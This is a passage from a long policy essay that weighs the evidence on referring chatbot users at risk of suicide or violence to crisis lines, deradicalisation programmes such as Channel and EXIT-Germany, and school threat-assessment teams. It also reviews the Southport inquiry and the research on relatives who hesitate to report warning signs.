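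An assistant could do some of the follow-up itself by asking the next day whether the user had called and what had happened. It would have to remember the crisis, which some users would not want, so it could ask permission before the first conversation ends.

### Deaths after the launch of 988

The best evidence that crisis lines save lives comes from the United States, which replaced the ten-digit number of its national suicide line with 988 in July 2022. The government also spent $1.5 billion expanding crisis centres. The line has since received nearly 18 million contacts, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*.

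Patel, Liu and Jena used deaths from January 1999 to June 2022 to estimate how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide after the 988 lifeline launched if the earlier trend had continued. Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* reports that their model predicted 39,901 deaths between the launch and December 2024. There were 35,529, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer.

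Harvard University's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) also describes how researchers looked for signs that the line itself was responsible. Suicide deaths were 18.2% lower than expected in the ten states where calls increased most, by 146%, and 10.6% lower in the ten where calls increased least, by 24%. The United Kingdom, which had not changed its services, saw no similar reduction.

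The 10.6% reduction in states with little growth in calls is almost as large as the national reduction. Unless a small increase in calls had a surprisingly big effect, something else was probably reducing deaths too, or the model's forecast of deaths was too high. The difference of 7.6 percentage points between the two groups of states is therefore a better guide to what the extra calls achieved. Other help offered in the states where calls grew more could still explain part of that difference. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers told the Associated Press they could not be certain that 988 was the only cause.

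Even half the estimated effect would mean more than 2,000 lives saved. The study also measured deaths, whereas most earlier research measured how callers felt. But the launch combined an easier number with a great deal of money for counsellors to answer it, and an assistant that displays the number adds neither counsellors nor money.

### Callers who might hurt someone else

None of this research shows that a crisis line can prevent an attack on someone else. The two reviews cover suicidal thoughts, distress and use of services, and neither assesses whether callers later harmed other people.

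Many attackers are suicidal, so a counsellor who helps a man through a suicidal night may also prevent a shooting. Listening calmly and asking direct questions should help with both dangers. But feeling less distressed may not make someone with a political cause less dangerous, since his plan may not have come from distress. Someone who has decided that his colleagues deserve to die may sound calm throughout the call.

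A counsellor and a suicidal caller can often agree on keeping the caller safe, but with a homicidal caller the counsellor must also think about someone who isn't on the line and doesn't know about the danger. The counsellor needs to find out whether the caller has a particular target or a weapon, and how far the plan has gone, without making the conversation feel like an interrogation. ASIST, the course in the randomized trial, teaches suicide intervention. The 988 line now takes calls about many kinds of mental health crisis, but its counsellors may not have practised talking to a man who describes a plan to kill his former colleagues. There seems to be little public evidence about how well crisis-line staff handle such calls, or how many have trained for them.

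Training all crisis counsellors in threat assessment would be hard to justify because so few callers would be future attackers. In the earlier worked example, a classifier flagged about a million users, of whom 900 were future attackers. If a tenth of all flagged users contacted a crisis line, counsellors would hear from about 100,000 people, including 90 future attackers. Crisis lines could probably absorb the extra contacts, since 988 alone received 6.5 million in 2024, but a counsellor might work for years without speaking to one of the 90. A more realistic option would be a small specialist team, trained in threat assessment, to which ordinary counsellors could transfer calls about possible violence.

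An AI company should find out how a service handles callers who talk about violence before showing users its number. If a man who talks about killing others is sent to a line that deals only with suicide, a frightened volunteer could hang up or call the police.

### Confidentiality and unwanted emergency visits

Crisis lines generally promise confidentiality but make exceptions when someone's life is in immediate danger. Counsellors in the American network should first try to agree on a safety plan with the caller, and should send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by transgender people, however, does not send them without consent. Samaritans, the main British helpline, keeps most conversations private but makes an exception for information about terrorism.

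Few crisis line callers receive an unwanted visit from emergency services. The 988 line has said that under 2% of its contacts involve emergency services, and some of those callers agree to the visit. Koko told worried users that such interventions happen in less than 1% of cases. Unwanted visits are much more common among callers in serious danger. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to eight American centres from people whom counsellors had judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. In about a quarter of these calls, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation.

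Both figures are accurate, but an assistant that quoted only the first to a man with a gun and a plan would mislead him. His chance of a police visit would be far higher than 1%, and probably even higher if he named a victim. It would be more honest to tell him that most calls stay private, that the counsellor may call for help if someone's life is in immediate danger, and that he can ask about the line's rules before giving his name.

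Fear of such visits discourages people from seeking help. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite research in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalization as a barrier to treatment. The fear has some basis, because in the United States mental health calls to the emergency number 911 often bring the police. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* lists arrests, injuries and shootings among the possible consequences.

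There is less research on how an unwanted intervention affects someone's trust. Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been through involuntary psychiatric hospitalization. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some had become unwilling to reveal suicidal feelings. The study was small and covered hospital treatment rather than crisis lines, but it suggests that a forced intervention can make the person's next crisis harder to detect. A counsellor may reasonably accept that risk when a caller is about to attack someone, but it is harder to accept for the many callers who only sounded dangerous.

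Sending the counsellor a summary of the chat could identify someone who would otherwise have called anonymously, and any mistake in the summary would shape the counsellor's first impression. The assistant could show the user the summary and let him correct or delete parts of it before he agrees to send it.

### Offering help to people searching for abuse images

Suicide prevention mostly reaches people who are a danger to themselves. The closest precedent for reaching possible offenders online is reThink, a British project that tried to direct people searching for sexual images of children to the Stop It Now helpline. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, runs the helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children*.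 Callers can remain anonymous.

In February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub began showing a warning to UK users who entered certain search terms. In March 2022 the project added a chatbot, which told users that the material they were searching for was illegal and offered information about Stop It Now. The chatbot used fixed replies, and about 80% of the people who interacted with it pressed buttons instead of typing. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues analysed data up to August 2023 in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024).

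| Step | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot displayed | 2.8 million | |
| User asked for information about Stop It Now | 1,656 | One per 1,700 displays |
| User clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | One per 5,700 displays |
| Call or chat with the helpline, probably prompted by the chatbot or warning | 68 | One per 41,000 displays |

These rates are very low, but they understate the share of people who responded, because the same person could see the chatbot many times. Some search terms were also ambiguous, so not everyone who saw it was looking for illegal material. The 68 contacts came from 46 identified people. Helpline staff could recognise these contacts only when callers mentioned a chatbot or warning, so they may have missed others. Some of the 68 may have come from people who saw a warning on a different website.

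The project seems to have had more effect on searches than on calls for help. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The rate was 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when it was temporarily switched off. This suggests that the chatbot discouraged some searches. But the rate was also falling over the whole period, and the researchers had no data from before the first warning, so they could not measure the project's overall effect. They also couldn't tell whether people had stopped looking for such images or had gone to another site.

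The chatbot was busiest at about 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed, and the helpline did not open at weekends. The chatbot mishandled about half of the typed conversations that the researchers could examine. Requests for information declined over time, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message. Scanlan and colleagues recommend letting users move directly from the chatbot to a live conversation with a person.

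Some callers wanted help to change, while others wanted the helpline to remove the warning so they could carry on. Several were terrified that they were on a watch list or would go to prison, even though the project had offered them an anonymous service. People who had talked to a chatbot about killing someone would probably be at least as afraid. This is another reason to explain clearly who can see what information before asking them to call.

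A modern assistant has advantages over reThink. It can answer an unexpected question, and many users have already chosen to talk to it, whereas Pornhub's visitors were trying to do something else. If it still achieved only reThink's rate of one contact per 41,000 displays, showing a helpline once to each of the million flagged users in the worked example would produce about 24 calls, probably none of them from a future attacker. At the 10% rate assumed earlier, about 90 future attackers would call. Because these estimates are so far apart, a company needs to measure how many of its own users follow through rather than assume that displaying a helpline does much good.

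### ThroughLine's plan for violent extremism

One small company, ThroughLine, already handles much of the hand-off from the largest chatbots. It supplies helpline referrals to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its founder, a former youth worker named Elliot Taylor, runs it from his home in rural New Zealand. According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (April 2026), when a company's AI detects a possible crisis, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which matches them with a suitable service nearby. ThroughLine constantly checks its network of about 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, which matters because an out-of-date number could waste a desperate person's only attempt to get help.

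The referrals have covered problems such as self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. Taylor wants to add violent extremism, and in April he was discussing this with the Christchurch Call. With guidance from the Christchurch Call, ThroughLine would develop a chatbot trained to respond to people who show signs of extremism, and would combine it with referrals to human mental health services. Taylor said specialists would help shape the chatbot's responses. An adviser to the Christchurch Call also hoped to offer the tool to parents and to moderators of gaming forums.

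The human part of the plan will probably be harder to build. Almost every country has some kind of suicide helpline, but far fewer have a service for people attracted to violent extremism, and staff on a general mental health line may not know how to help them. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the tool's success might depend on the quality of the follow-up and of the services it sends people to. The plan also fits an ideological attacker better than a man who wants revenge on his former employer, unless ThroughLine defines extremism very broadly.

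ThroughLine had not decided whether the tool would ever alert the authorities about a dangerous user. Taylor said any such feature would take into account the risk of making the person's behaviour worse. He also objected to chatbots that end the conversation after someone reveals a crisis, because nobody else then knows about it and the person may still have no support. His company sells the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. However, the low uptake of displayed helplines supports him, because it means a user cut off with only a phone number will probably not call it.

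The technology was in testing in April, with no release date, and no launch appears to have been announced by early December 2026. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reported in November that the Christchurch Call Foundation had used its Elevate benchmark to test 11 chatbots for radicalisation risk. For now, a user who tells ChatGPT that he is drawn to an extremist movement cannot count on it to connect him with a person trained to help him leave.

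## How well programmes that turn people away from violence work

Referring a user to a service can help only as much as the service itself does. A crisis line may help someone through one bad night, but turning them away from violence usually takes months, and the services that attempt it are few and small. The two main kinds are voluntary exit programmes and multi-agency case management. Exit programmes, mostly run by charities, work with people who want to leave an extremist movement and usually expect them to make the first contact. In multi-agency case management, a worried teacher, nurse or police officer refers a person, and officials from several services decide together what to offer.

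### From referral to closing a case

The best-documented example of case management is Channel, which operates in England and Wales as part of Prevent, the British government's programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. Since 2015 the law has required schools, councils, health services, prisons and the police to look out for people at risk. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers assess each referral using a standard form introduced in September 2024. If they see a risk of radicalisation, they send the case to a local panel, which the council chairs and which can include police officers, social workers, teachers and mental health staff.

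The panel decides whether to adopt the case and what to offer. It might arrange mental health care, help with education and work, a religious scholar, or a mentor who discusses the person's beliefs with him. He must consent, or a parent must if he is under 18. According to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025), the panel reviews progress every month and closes the case when it sees no further risk of radicalisation. It then checks on him at least twice, after six months and after a year. If he refuses support or seems too dangerous for Channel, the police may manage the case with other agencies.

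Channel is voluntary, but referrals to it go through the police. An AI company that sent a user's details to Prevent would therefore be referring that user to the police, even if it described this as connecting them with support.

Exit programmes avoid that problem. A former police detective and a former neo-Nazi founded EXIT-Germany in 2000. It helps people plan a safe break from the far right, find work or somewhere else to live, and re-examine their beliefs. Exit Sweden began in 1998 at Fryshuset, a youth centre in Stockholm, and employs former extremists as coaches. Former extremists also founded Life After Hate, in the United States in 2011, which combines peer support with help from social workers. People who contact these groups decide how much to reveal, much as callers to a crisis line do.

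### What the systematic reviews found

The most thorough review of case management is *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (2024). Lewis, Marsden and their colleagues carried it out for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. In the first part, they looked for evidence that case management reduces radicalisation and for research on whether staff deliver it as intended. In the second, they drew on reviews of similar work with other kinds of violence.

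*Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025), which summarises the review, concludes that the effects of case management remain poorly understood because nobody has produced robust impact evaluations. Case management may work well, do nothing or sometimes make matters worse.

Research on how programmes are delivered is richer. Lewis and Marsden divide the work into stages, from identifying and assessing a client to planning, delivering and monitoring support, and find that programmes run better when a well-resourced system connects the stages. Trust, expertise and the relationship between worker and client also help. The findings suggest that a user is easily lost between stages, which matters to anyone designing a hand-off. However, they come mainly from practitioners' and clients' accounts, and a programme that runs smoothly may not prevent violence.

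A broader review by Jugl and colleagues (2021) found slightly more. They searched about 14,000 documents for evaluations of psychosocial programmes against extremism and found nine that met their standards. On average, participants did better than comparison groups by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The programmes varied a good deal, and it is much easier to change extremist attitudes than to change whether someone attacks.

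One of the stronger individual studies took place in Sri Lanka after its civil war. Webber and colleagues (2018) compared 490 detained members of the Tamil Tigers who went through a full rehabilitation programme with 111 who received very little rehabilitation. After a year, extremist views had fallen further in the full-programme group. These were members of a defeated army in government custody, so the study is weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect a man acting alone who can close the chat whenever he likes.

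### Exit programmes

EXIT-Germany has reported that it helped more than 500 people leave the far right and that about 3% of them returned. In Sweden, a 2001 evaluation by the National Council for Crime Prevention found that nearly all of the roughly 130 people Exit had worked with had left the white power movement.

Neither programme had a comparison group. People who telephone an exit programme have usually started to doubt the movement, and many extremists leave without help when they get older, find a partner or fall out with their friends. Staff may also never hear about former clients who go back. The programmes may well have made leaving faster and safer, but their figures cannot show by how much.

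There is even less evidence on whether Life After Hate's work is effective, since no controlled evaluation of it appears to have been published. The charity also lost a $400,000 federal grant in 2017, which the Obama administration awarded in January and the Trump administration withdrew a few months later. A company that referred users to a charity like this would need to check its funding and the evidence for its work, as well as whether its phone number still worked.

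Leaving a group is also a poor measure of success for lone actors. Many of them have no group to leave, although terrorists who attack alone often have some ties to a movement. And people can leave without changing their minds. Simi and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former American white supremacists, many of whom described hateful thoughts and reactions that returned years later against their wishes. Someone can also keep extreme beliefs but give up any idea of acting on them. That outcome matters most to the public, but an exit programme might record it as a failure.

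### What Channel's figures show

Channel publishes more figures than most programmes. The latest cover the year to September 2025, when Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, 39% more than the year before (Rennolds, 2026, *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*). ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* gives the numbers for the later stages. The two years in the table overlap by six months.

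| Stage | Year to March 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to Prevent | 8,778 | 10,293 |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 1,727 | 2,159 |
| Adopted as a Channel case | 1,472 | 1,810 |
| Consented to support, where recorded | 55% | 56% |

In the year to March 2025, the police and their partners filtered out 80% of referrals before they reached a panel, and directed most of those people to other services, such as schools and health care. Of the people whose cases panels adopted, nearly half refused support or had parents who refused it. In all, 767 people were recorded as agreeing to support, or about one for every eleven referrals.

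Of the 1,123 adopted cases that had closed by September 2025, 949 ended with no further radicalisation concerns. That is 85%, the figure most likely to be quoted as a success rate. It is based on panels' judgements when they closed the cases, and it cannot be credited to mentoring because many of these people never had any. The Home Office explains that the 949 include people whom a panel adopted only to find out whether they were at risk, and people who were already getting help elsewhere. They also include people who turned down support. Records show that 616 people refused consent, but only 174 closed cases ended because someone withdrew or the panel withdrew them, and 349 cases were still open. Even if all 523 of those cases involved a refusal, at least 93 people who refused must be among the 949, and the true number is probably much higher.

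*Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, is more favourable. It found evidence of a positive impact on people who receive support, and praised the way agencies work together on panels. It also concluded that it is inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism, and so did not give its usual verdict on value for money. Prevent Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against the programme, overstated this in the headline of its response, which claimed that the auditors had found no evidence that Prevent is effective. But the group also draws attention to the auditors' finding that the Home Office has done only limited work to evaluate Channel and has delayed some of its own research, which is hard to excuse after more than ten years and over 6,000 people supported.

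### Threat assessment in schools

Schools offer better evidence, partly because threats there are common enough to study. The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues developed the Virginia guidelines, under which a school team interviews a student who has made a threat, along with any witnesses. The team usually includes an administrator, a counsellor and a police officer. It resolves a joke or an outburst quickly, often with an explanation and an apology. If the threat seems serious, the team warns the intended victim, takes precautions and draws up a plan for the student.

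Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) tested the guidelines by randomly assigning 40 schools either to train their teams at once or to wait, then following 201 students who had made threats. In the trained schools, the odds that a student received counselling were about four times as high as in the others, and the odds of a long suspension were about a third as high. The trial was far too small to show whether the guidelines prevented shootings, and Cornell was testing his own method.

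A later study by Cornell and colleagues (2018) bears on whether such teams can tell serious threats from the rest. It covered 1,865 cases from 785 Virginia schools. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high when the team had classed it as serious. That is impressive, given that teams presumably took more precautions in those cases. However, some teams may have recorded a threat as serious because the student had already tried to act on it.

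The school teams could talk to the student, his teachers and his parents, and follow up with him in person. An AI company cannot do this from a transcript, but if a teenager's school has a trained team, encouraging him to talk to a counsellor there may be better than referring him to a national helpline. It might also reach the kind of attacker who is most likely to tell someone beforehand.

### Therapy and a job

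Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) tested READI, a more expensive programme in Chicago for men at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. It offered 18 months of subsidised work together with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble. The researchers randomly offered places to some of 2,456 men and followed everyone for 20 months. An overall index of serious violence did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but after an adjustment for the number of outcomes tested, chance could still explain the fall.

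The programme's effect seemed to depend on how men entered it. An algorithm selected some from police records, while outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others. The benefits were concentrated among the men whom outreach workers referred, whose arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%. Perhaps the workers could recognise who was ready to change, which arrest records don't show. Results for part of a sample are less reliable than results for the whole, and street violence differs from a planned massacre. Still, the trial suggests that if a company ranks its users by risk, those it ranks as most dangerous may not be the ones whom a programme can help most.

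### Approaching extremists online

Programmes can contact people first. Davey, Birdwell and Skellett (2018) describe a trial by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in which former extremists and other trained people sent private Facebook messages to about 800 users who appeared to hold extreme right-wing or Islamist views. Most did not reply. The researchers saw signs of a positive effect in about one in ten of the longer conversations, or only a handful of people.

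They judged those signs from what people wrote, with no comparison group. Such evidence deserves less weight because, in the Reddit experiment, pleasant conversations with a chatbot produced no detectable change in behaviour. The low reply rate is not very surprising, since the messages came unexpectedly from strangers who had been reading these people's posts. An assistant would start with someone who is already talking to it. It could ask whether he would like to talk to a person who once believed the same things, and not reveal his name to anyone unless he said yes.

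### Why success is so hard to show

If only 1% of a programme's clients would have attacked someone without help, 99% would not attack anyone even if the programme had no effect. A low rate of violence among former clients is therefore weak evidence that the programme works unless the rate was higher among similar people who did not take part.

A trial could provide that comparison by offering support to a randomly chosen half of eligible people. Let p₁ be the attack rate without support, here 1%, and p₂ the rate with it, here 0.5%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive result and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is approximately:

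n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 4,700 people per group, or 9,300 in total. Roughly 47 people in the first group would attack someone, compared with 23 in the second. Going by Channel's latest figures, about 1,000 people a year consent to support, so the trial would need more than nine years to recruit enough people, even if it enrolled everyone who consented, and it would deny half of them help. A 1% attack rate is surely far too high for Channel's clients, many of whom are children who have said something alarming at school. At 0.1%, each group would need about 47,000 people.

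A randomized trial is unlikely because few officials would agree to withhold support from people they considered dangerous. Without randomization, researchers compare people who accept help with people who refuse it. Those who accept may have been less committed to violence from the start, or may have parents who make them attend, so they could do better even if the mentoring had no effect. Bias can also make a programme look less effective than it is, when panels put most effort into the most worrying cases and those clients then do worse than everyone else.

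Evaluators could learn more by measuring outcomes that are more common than attacks. They could record whether a client stopped planning, gave up a weapon, kept appointments, found work or came to police attention again. They could also randomly vary the kind of support or how soon it starts, so that every client still receives some. The Virginia trial used such a delay. Improving these outcomes is not the same as preventing an attack, but if a programme changed none of them, there would be little reason to think it prevents violence.

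### The Southport attacker

In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls and tried to kill eight other children and two adults at a dance class in Southport, in northern England. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. He had looked up school shootings on a school computer, posted about the former Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi and read about a terrorist attack at London Bridge. Officers closed all three referrals without sending him to a Channel panel.

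Several official reviews have examined why. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack* (2025) announced the first, which the police and the Home Office had commissioned jointly. Anderson (2025), then the interim Prevent commissioner, examined the case again, and a public inquiry under the retired judge Adrian Fulford reported in April 2026. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, summarised the inquiry's findings to Parliament in *The Southport Inquiry*. Police should have sent the boy to Channel, which could have assessed and managed the risk. They rejected him because he lacked a settled ideology, which went against the guidance at the time, although the thresholds were vague and officers applied them inconsistently. They also considered the three referrals separately rather than together, and professionals focused so much on his autism and vulnerability that they gave too little thought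 to the danger he posed to others. In its submission to the inquiry, CTPNW (2025), the regional counter-terrorism police, accepted that it had missed opportunities in all three referrals.

Several services besides Prevent knew about the Southport attacker. Lancashire Police went to his home after five calls and once found him with a knife in public. He had a conviction for a violent assault. Children's social care, mental health services and a youth offending team all dealt with him, but they shared information badly, and none had a full picture of the risk or took charge of it. Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure* reports that the inquiry made 67 recommendations, including one that the government consider a single risk-assessment tool for every public service.

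Channel might have prevented the murders, and it is fair to criticise the failure to try it. But the last referral came three years before the attack, and a mentor's influence at 14 could have faded by 17. Channel would also have needed a parent's consent, and Mahmood told Parliament that the boy's parents knew the risk he posed and did not cooperate with the authorities. If they had refused consent, as happens in nearly half of adopted cases, the police would have had to decide whether to manage him themselves.

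Another case in Anderson's review shows that someone can be accepted into Channel and still go on to kill. The man who murdered the Member of Parliament David Amess in October 2021 had an Islamist ideology, and a panel had adopted his case after his school referred him in 2014. He met a mentor once before the panel closed the case the following year. The checks that Channel now requires six and twelve months after a case closes could not by themselves have detected that his views had changed, or that he had stopped pretending, more than five years later.

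Both failures are relevant when an assistant refers a user to another service. Several agencies in Lancashire passed the Southport attacker to another service, and each could then regard its part as finished. An AI company that shows a dangerous user a phone number and closes his file would be doing the same. If a service has already turned the user away, the assistant should look for a better one, since a closed referral is weak evidence that he is safe.

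Since the attack, the Home Office has reviewed old cases, revised its thresholds and required senior approval before officers close repeat referrals. In July 2026 it also set up a cross-government taskforce (Civil Service World, *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme*, 2026). These changes address the mistakes in the case, but it is too early to know whether they have made the right people more likely to get help or have mainly produced more referrals.

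### People fixated on violence without an ideology

Some people are fascinated by massacres but care little about the cause behind them. In the year to September 2025, 56% of Prevent referrals were for people with no identified ideology, and another 818 (8%) were for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*.

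In the year to March 2025, Channel panels adopted 27% of referrals for a fascination with extreme violence, about the same as for Islamist extremism (26%) and somewhat fewer than for the extreme right (34%). But they adopted only 7% of the far larger group with no identified ideology. The gap is partly due to record-keeping, because officers may change the recorded type of concern as they learn more about someone who progresses through the system. For example, a teacher may refer a boy with no identified ideology, and an officer who speaks to him may then record the concern as a fascination with extreme violence.

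Children make up much of this group. The Children's Commissioner for England analysed 4,715 referrals of children and found that 86% of those without a clear ideology never reached a panel, compared with 60% of those with one. At least 65% of the children referred by schools and colleges went back to education settings when their cases closed. Some will have needed only a sensible teacher, but others went back to staff who had asked for help because they did not know what to do. Kate Dixon, a senior official at the Department for Education, told the Southport inquiry in October 2026 that Prevent was "not working" for schools (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*).

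Dixon wants the government to expand Prevent to cover these children. The case for this is that panels already exist in every area and bring the right agencies together, and that the warning behaviours threat assessors look for, such as fixation and planning, do not depend on ideology. But a mentor skilled at arguing about scripture or race has little to offer a boy who simply likes watching people die, and families may resist a counter-terrorism service when their son has shown no interest in any cause. The National Audit Office found that the growing share of referrals without a dominant ideology is already straining panels and raising the risk that areas will decide similar cases differently.

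A separate service might look more like Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police and mental health staff work together on cases of people obsessed with public figures and often arrange psychiatric care. James and Farnham (2016) compared the behaviour of 100 such people before and after the centre intervened, and found fewer alarming communications and contacts with the police afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and some of that improvement would be expected anyway because the centre steps in when people are behaving at their worst. But the approach starts from a person's behaviour and treatment needs, which suits a violence-fixated teenager or a vengeful employee better than a debate about doctrine.

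Mahmood conceded that there is not yet a clear approach to people who are fixated on violence but not vulnerable to terrorism. The second phase of the inquiry is due to recommend one in spring 2027. This is a problem for an AI company because a user who describes a planned massacre may well be in this group, and in Britain the assistant has no obvious specialist service to offer him.

### Whether services could absorb the referrals

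Prevent was under pressure before any chatbot referred users to it. England and Wales have 159 Channel panels, and the number of cases they discussed nearly doubled in the year to March 2025. Meanwhile, 27 priority councils will share £4.4 million in 2026–27, down from £9.5 million shared by 45 councils in 2020–21, according to Merrick (2026), in *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils*. Over the same period, the Home Office underspent its Prevent budget by an average of 17% a year, so some of the shortage was avoidable.

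In the worked example of a classifier with a billion users, about 10,700 people remained after human review. If one in twenty lived in England and Wales and all of them reached a panel, Channel would have about 540 more cases a year to discuss, an increase of a quarter. It could probably manage that with extra staff. If the company instead referred everyone the classifier flagged, before any human review, its 50,000 referrals would be nearly five times the number Prevent now receives from every school, hospital and police force combined, and the few future attackers among them would be harder to find.

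Exit programmes are smaller still. EXIT-Germany took well over a decade to reach a total of just over 500 people, and its methods depend on long relationships with a few experienced staff. Germany also has counselling services for Islamist extremists and their families, Denmark has local partnerships of police and social workers, Montreal has a centre that people worried about radicalisation can call, and Australia runs some programmes too. Most of these work in one or two languages and restrict whom they accept. Marsden and Lewis note in *How do case management tools work to counter radicalisation* that the research comes largely from the Global North and that conflict-affected countries attract less investment in such programmes. A user in Lagos or Karachi may therefore have no comparable programme to go to, even though he is talking to the same assistant as a user in Germany.

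ThroughLine's directory of crisis services shows that one company can keep track of helplines around the world. A directory of programmes that turn people away from violence would be much shorter but need more detail. It would have to record whom each programme takes, whether it has places, whether it shares names with the police and how it handles someone who wants to kill his former colleagues for no political reason. Where no suitable programme exists for him, the assistant might do better to suggest a doctor, a community mental health team or a trusted relative than a counter-terrorism service that will not accept him.

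AI companies could also pay for more places in exit programmes. A company with a billion users could easily afford a grant for ten more caseworkers, which could make a programme several times larger. The grant should come with an evaluation, ideally one that varies how quickly or in what way people get help, because otherwise the company would be sending users to services whose effects nobody has measured. The programme should also remain free to refuse clients and to keep their conversations from the company.

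## Helping relatives and friends who notice warning signs

A man planning an attack may turn down every service an assistant offers, or never use an assistant, but his sister might still ask one for advice. She has known him for years, can see whether he has stopped sleeping or bought a gun, and can talk to him again tomorrow. A company reviewer reading a transcript has none of these advantages. Helping her also doesn't require scanning anyone's chats, because she starts the conversation and decides what to reveal.

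OpenAI scans chats, and a sister who repeats her brother's threat types much the same words as he would, so she could be mistaken for the person making it. If a company wants relatives to ask for help, its classifiers and reviewers need to recognise when a user is worried about someone else, and the company should tell users what happens to those chats.

### Why people hesitate to report someone close

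Researchers in four countries have asked members of the public what they would do if a friend or relative seemed to be moving towards violence. The first study, in Australia in 2015, had 33 participants, who cared about the person and saw the authorities as a last resort. Many knew of no way to report except the national security hotline.

The British version, CREST's *Community Reporting Thresholds*, covered 48 members of the public and 18 professionals. Again, the main reason for reporting was concern for the person, alongside a duty to protect others. Almost everyone would try to dissuade him, or ask others close to him to try, before going to the police. Most wanted to speak to a local officer face to face so they could see how seriously the officer took them. They also wanted to hear what happened afterwards, and the professionals had not realised how much this mattered to them.

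The American report *Community Reporting Thresholds* (Eisenman, Weine and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that included 123 members of the public in California and Illinois. *Obstacles and facilitators to intimate bystanders reporting violent extremism or targeted violence* (2023) gives the results in more detail. Participants considered a scenario about a white supremacist with a religious target, a man of colour drawn to religious extremism, or an aggrieved employee who looked up mass shootings at work. The motive made little difference to their answers, although only white participants could choose the white supremacist scenario.

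Many doubted their own judgement and wondered whether the police would do anything before a crime had happened. Others feared that officers would shoot the man or ruin his life over something he didn't mean, that he would take revenge on them for reporting him, or that he would attack sooner if he found out about the report. A few said they would never call the police, mainly because someone might be deported.

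Participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing their concerns with different people and agencies, from 1 (most comfortable) to 10 (least). Mental health professionals averaged 2.9, friends 3.8 and relatives 4.1. White participants gave the police an average of 3.6, compared with 4.6 among other participants, and the gap was wider for the FBI (4.1 and 6.0). An assistant that always answers "call the police" would therefore suit some users much better than others.

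Most participants said they would start by searching online for warning signs, local services and ways to talk to the person. The interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people might now ask a chatbot instead. One Muslim man said he would rather ask somebody in person, because searching for such things might draw attention to him. Fear of surveillance can therefore discourage people from searching for help even when they are trying to prevent an attack.

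A Canadian study of 97 people found similar hesitation. According to CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026), most participants preferred confidentiality to complete anonymity because an anonymous reporter cannot easily receive follow-up. They also wanted legal advice, and some expected to need counselling themselves.

All four studies used invented situations, and people may imagine themselves acting more decisively than they really would. Almost all the American participants said they would eventually involve the police if the danger seemed serious, but records of real mass shootings suggest that many people who heard about the attacker's plans told nobody. In real life, warning signs are also mixed in with ordinary bad moods, whereas an interviewer presents only the worrying signs.

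### What good advice would contain

An assistant should first ask whether anyone is in danger now and, if so, give short emergency advice before anything else. If the brother has a weapon and says he is about to use it, or has set off towards a target, the sister should get herself safe and call the emergency number. She can tell the dispatcher about any weapons and mental illness, and ask for officers trained in crisis work, which may ease her fear of a needless shooting.

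If there is more time, the assistant can help her separate what she saw or heard from what she has concluded. "He said on Tuesday that his manager would be sorry" is more useful to a counsellor or police officer than "he has become dangerous". The assistant can ask about a target, a weapon, a date, practical preparations and any recent loss. It should not judge whether he is dangerous, because it has only one person's account of him.

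People in the interview studies tended to wait for something concrete, such as a named plan or date, before reporting. Waiting protects harmless people from the police, but a concrete sign may come too late or never. CNA recommends teaching bystanders about less obvious signs and offering other options to those who aren't ready to report. An assistant could encourage the sister to consult someone well before she has grounds for an emergency call.

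That person might be a doctor, a therapist, a faith leader, or someone on a school's threat assessment team or in an exit programme. The assistant should explain whom each might tell. Some of the American participants knew that therapists may have to report a threat, and most of them saw this as an advantage because the professional would make the decision. A relative who fears the police may feel differently, and she should know who might be told before she gives a name.

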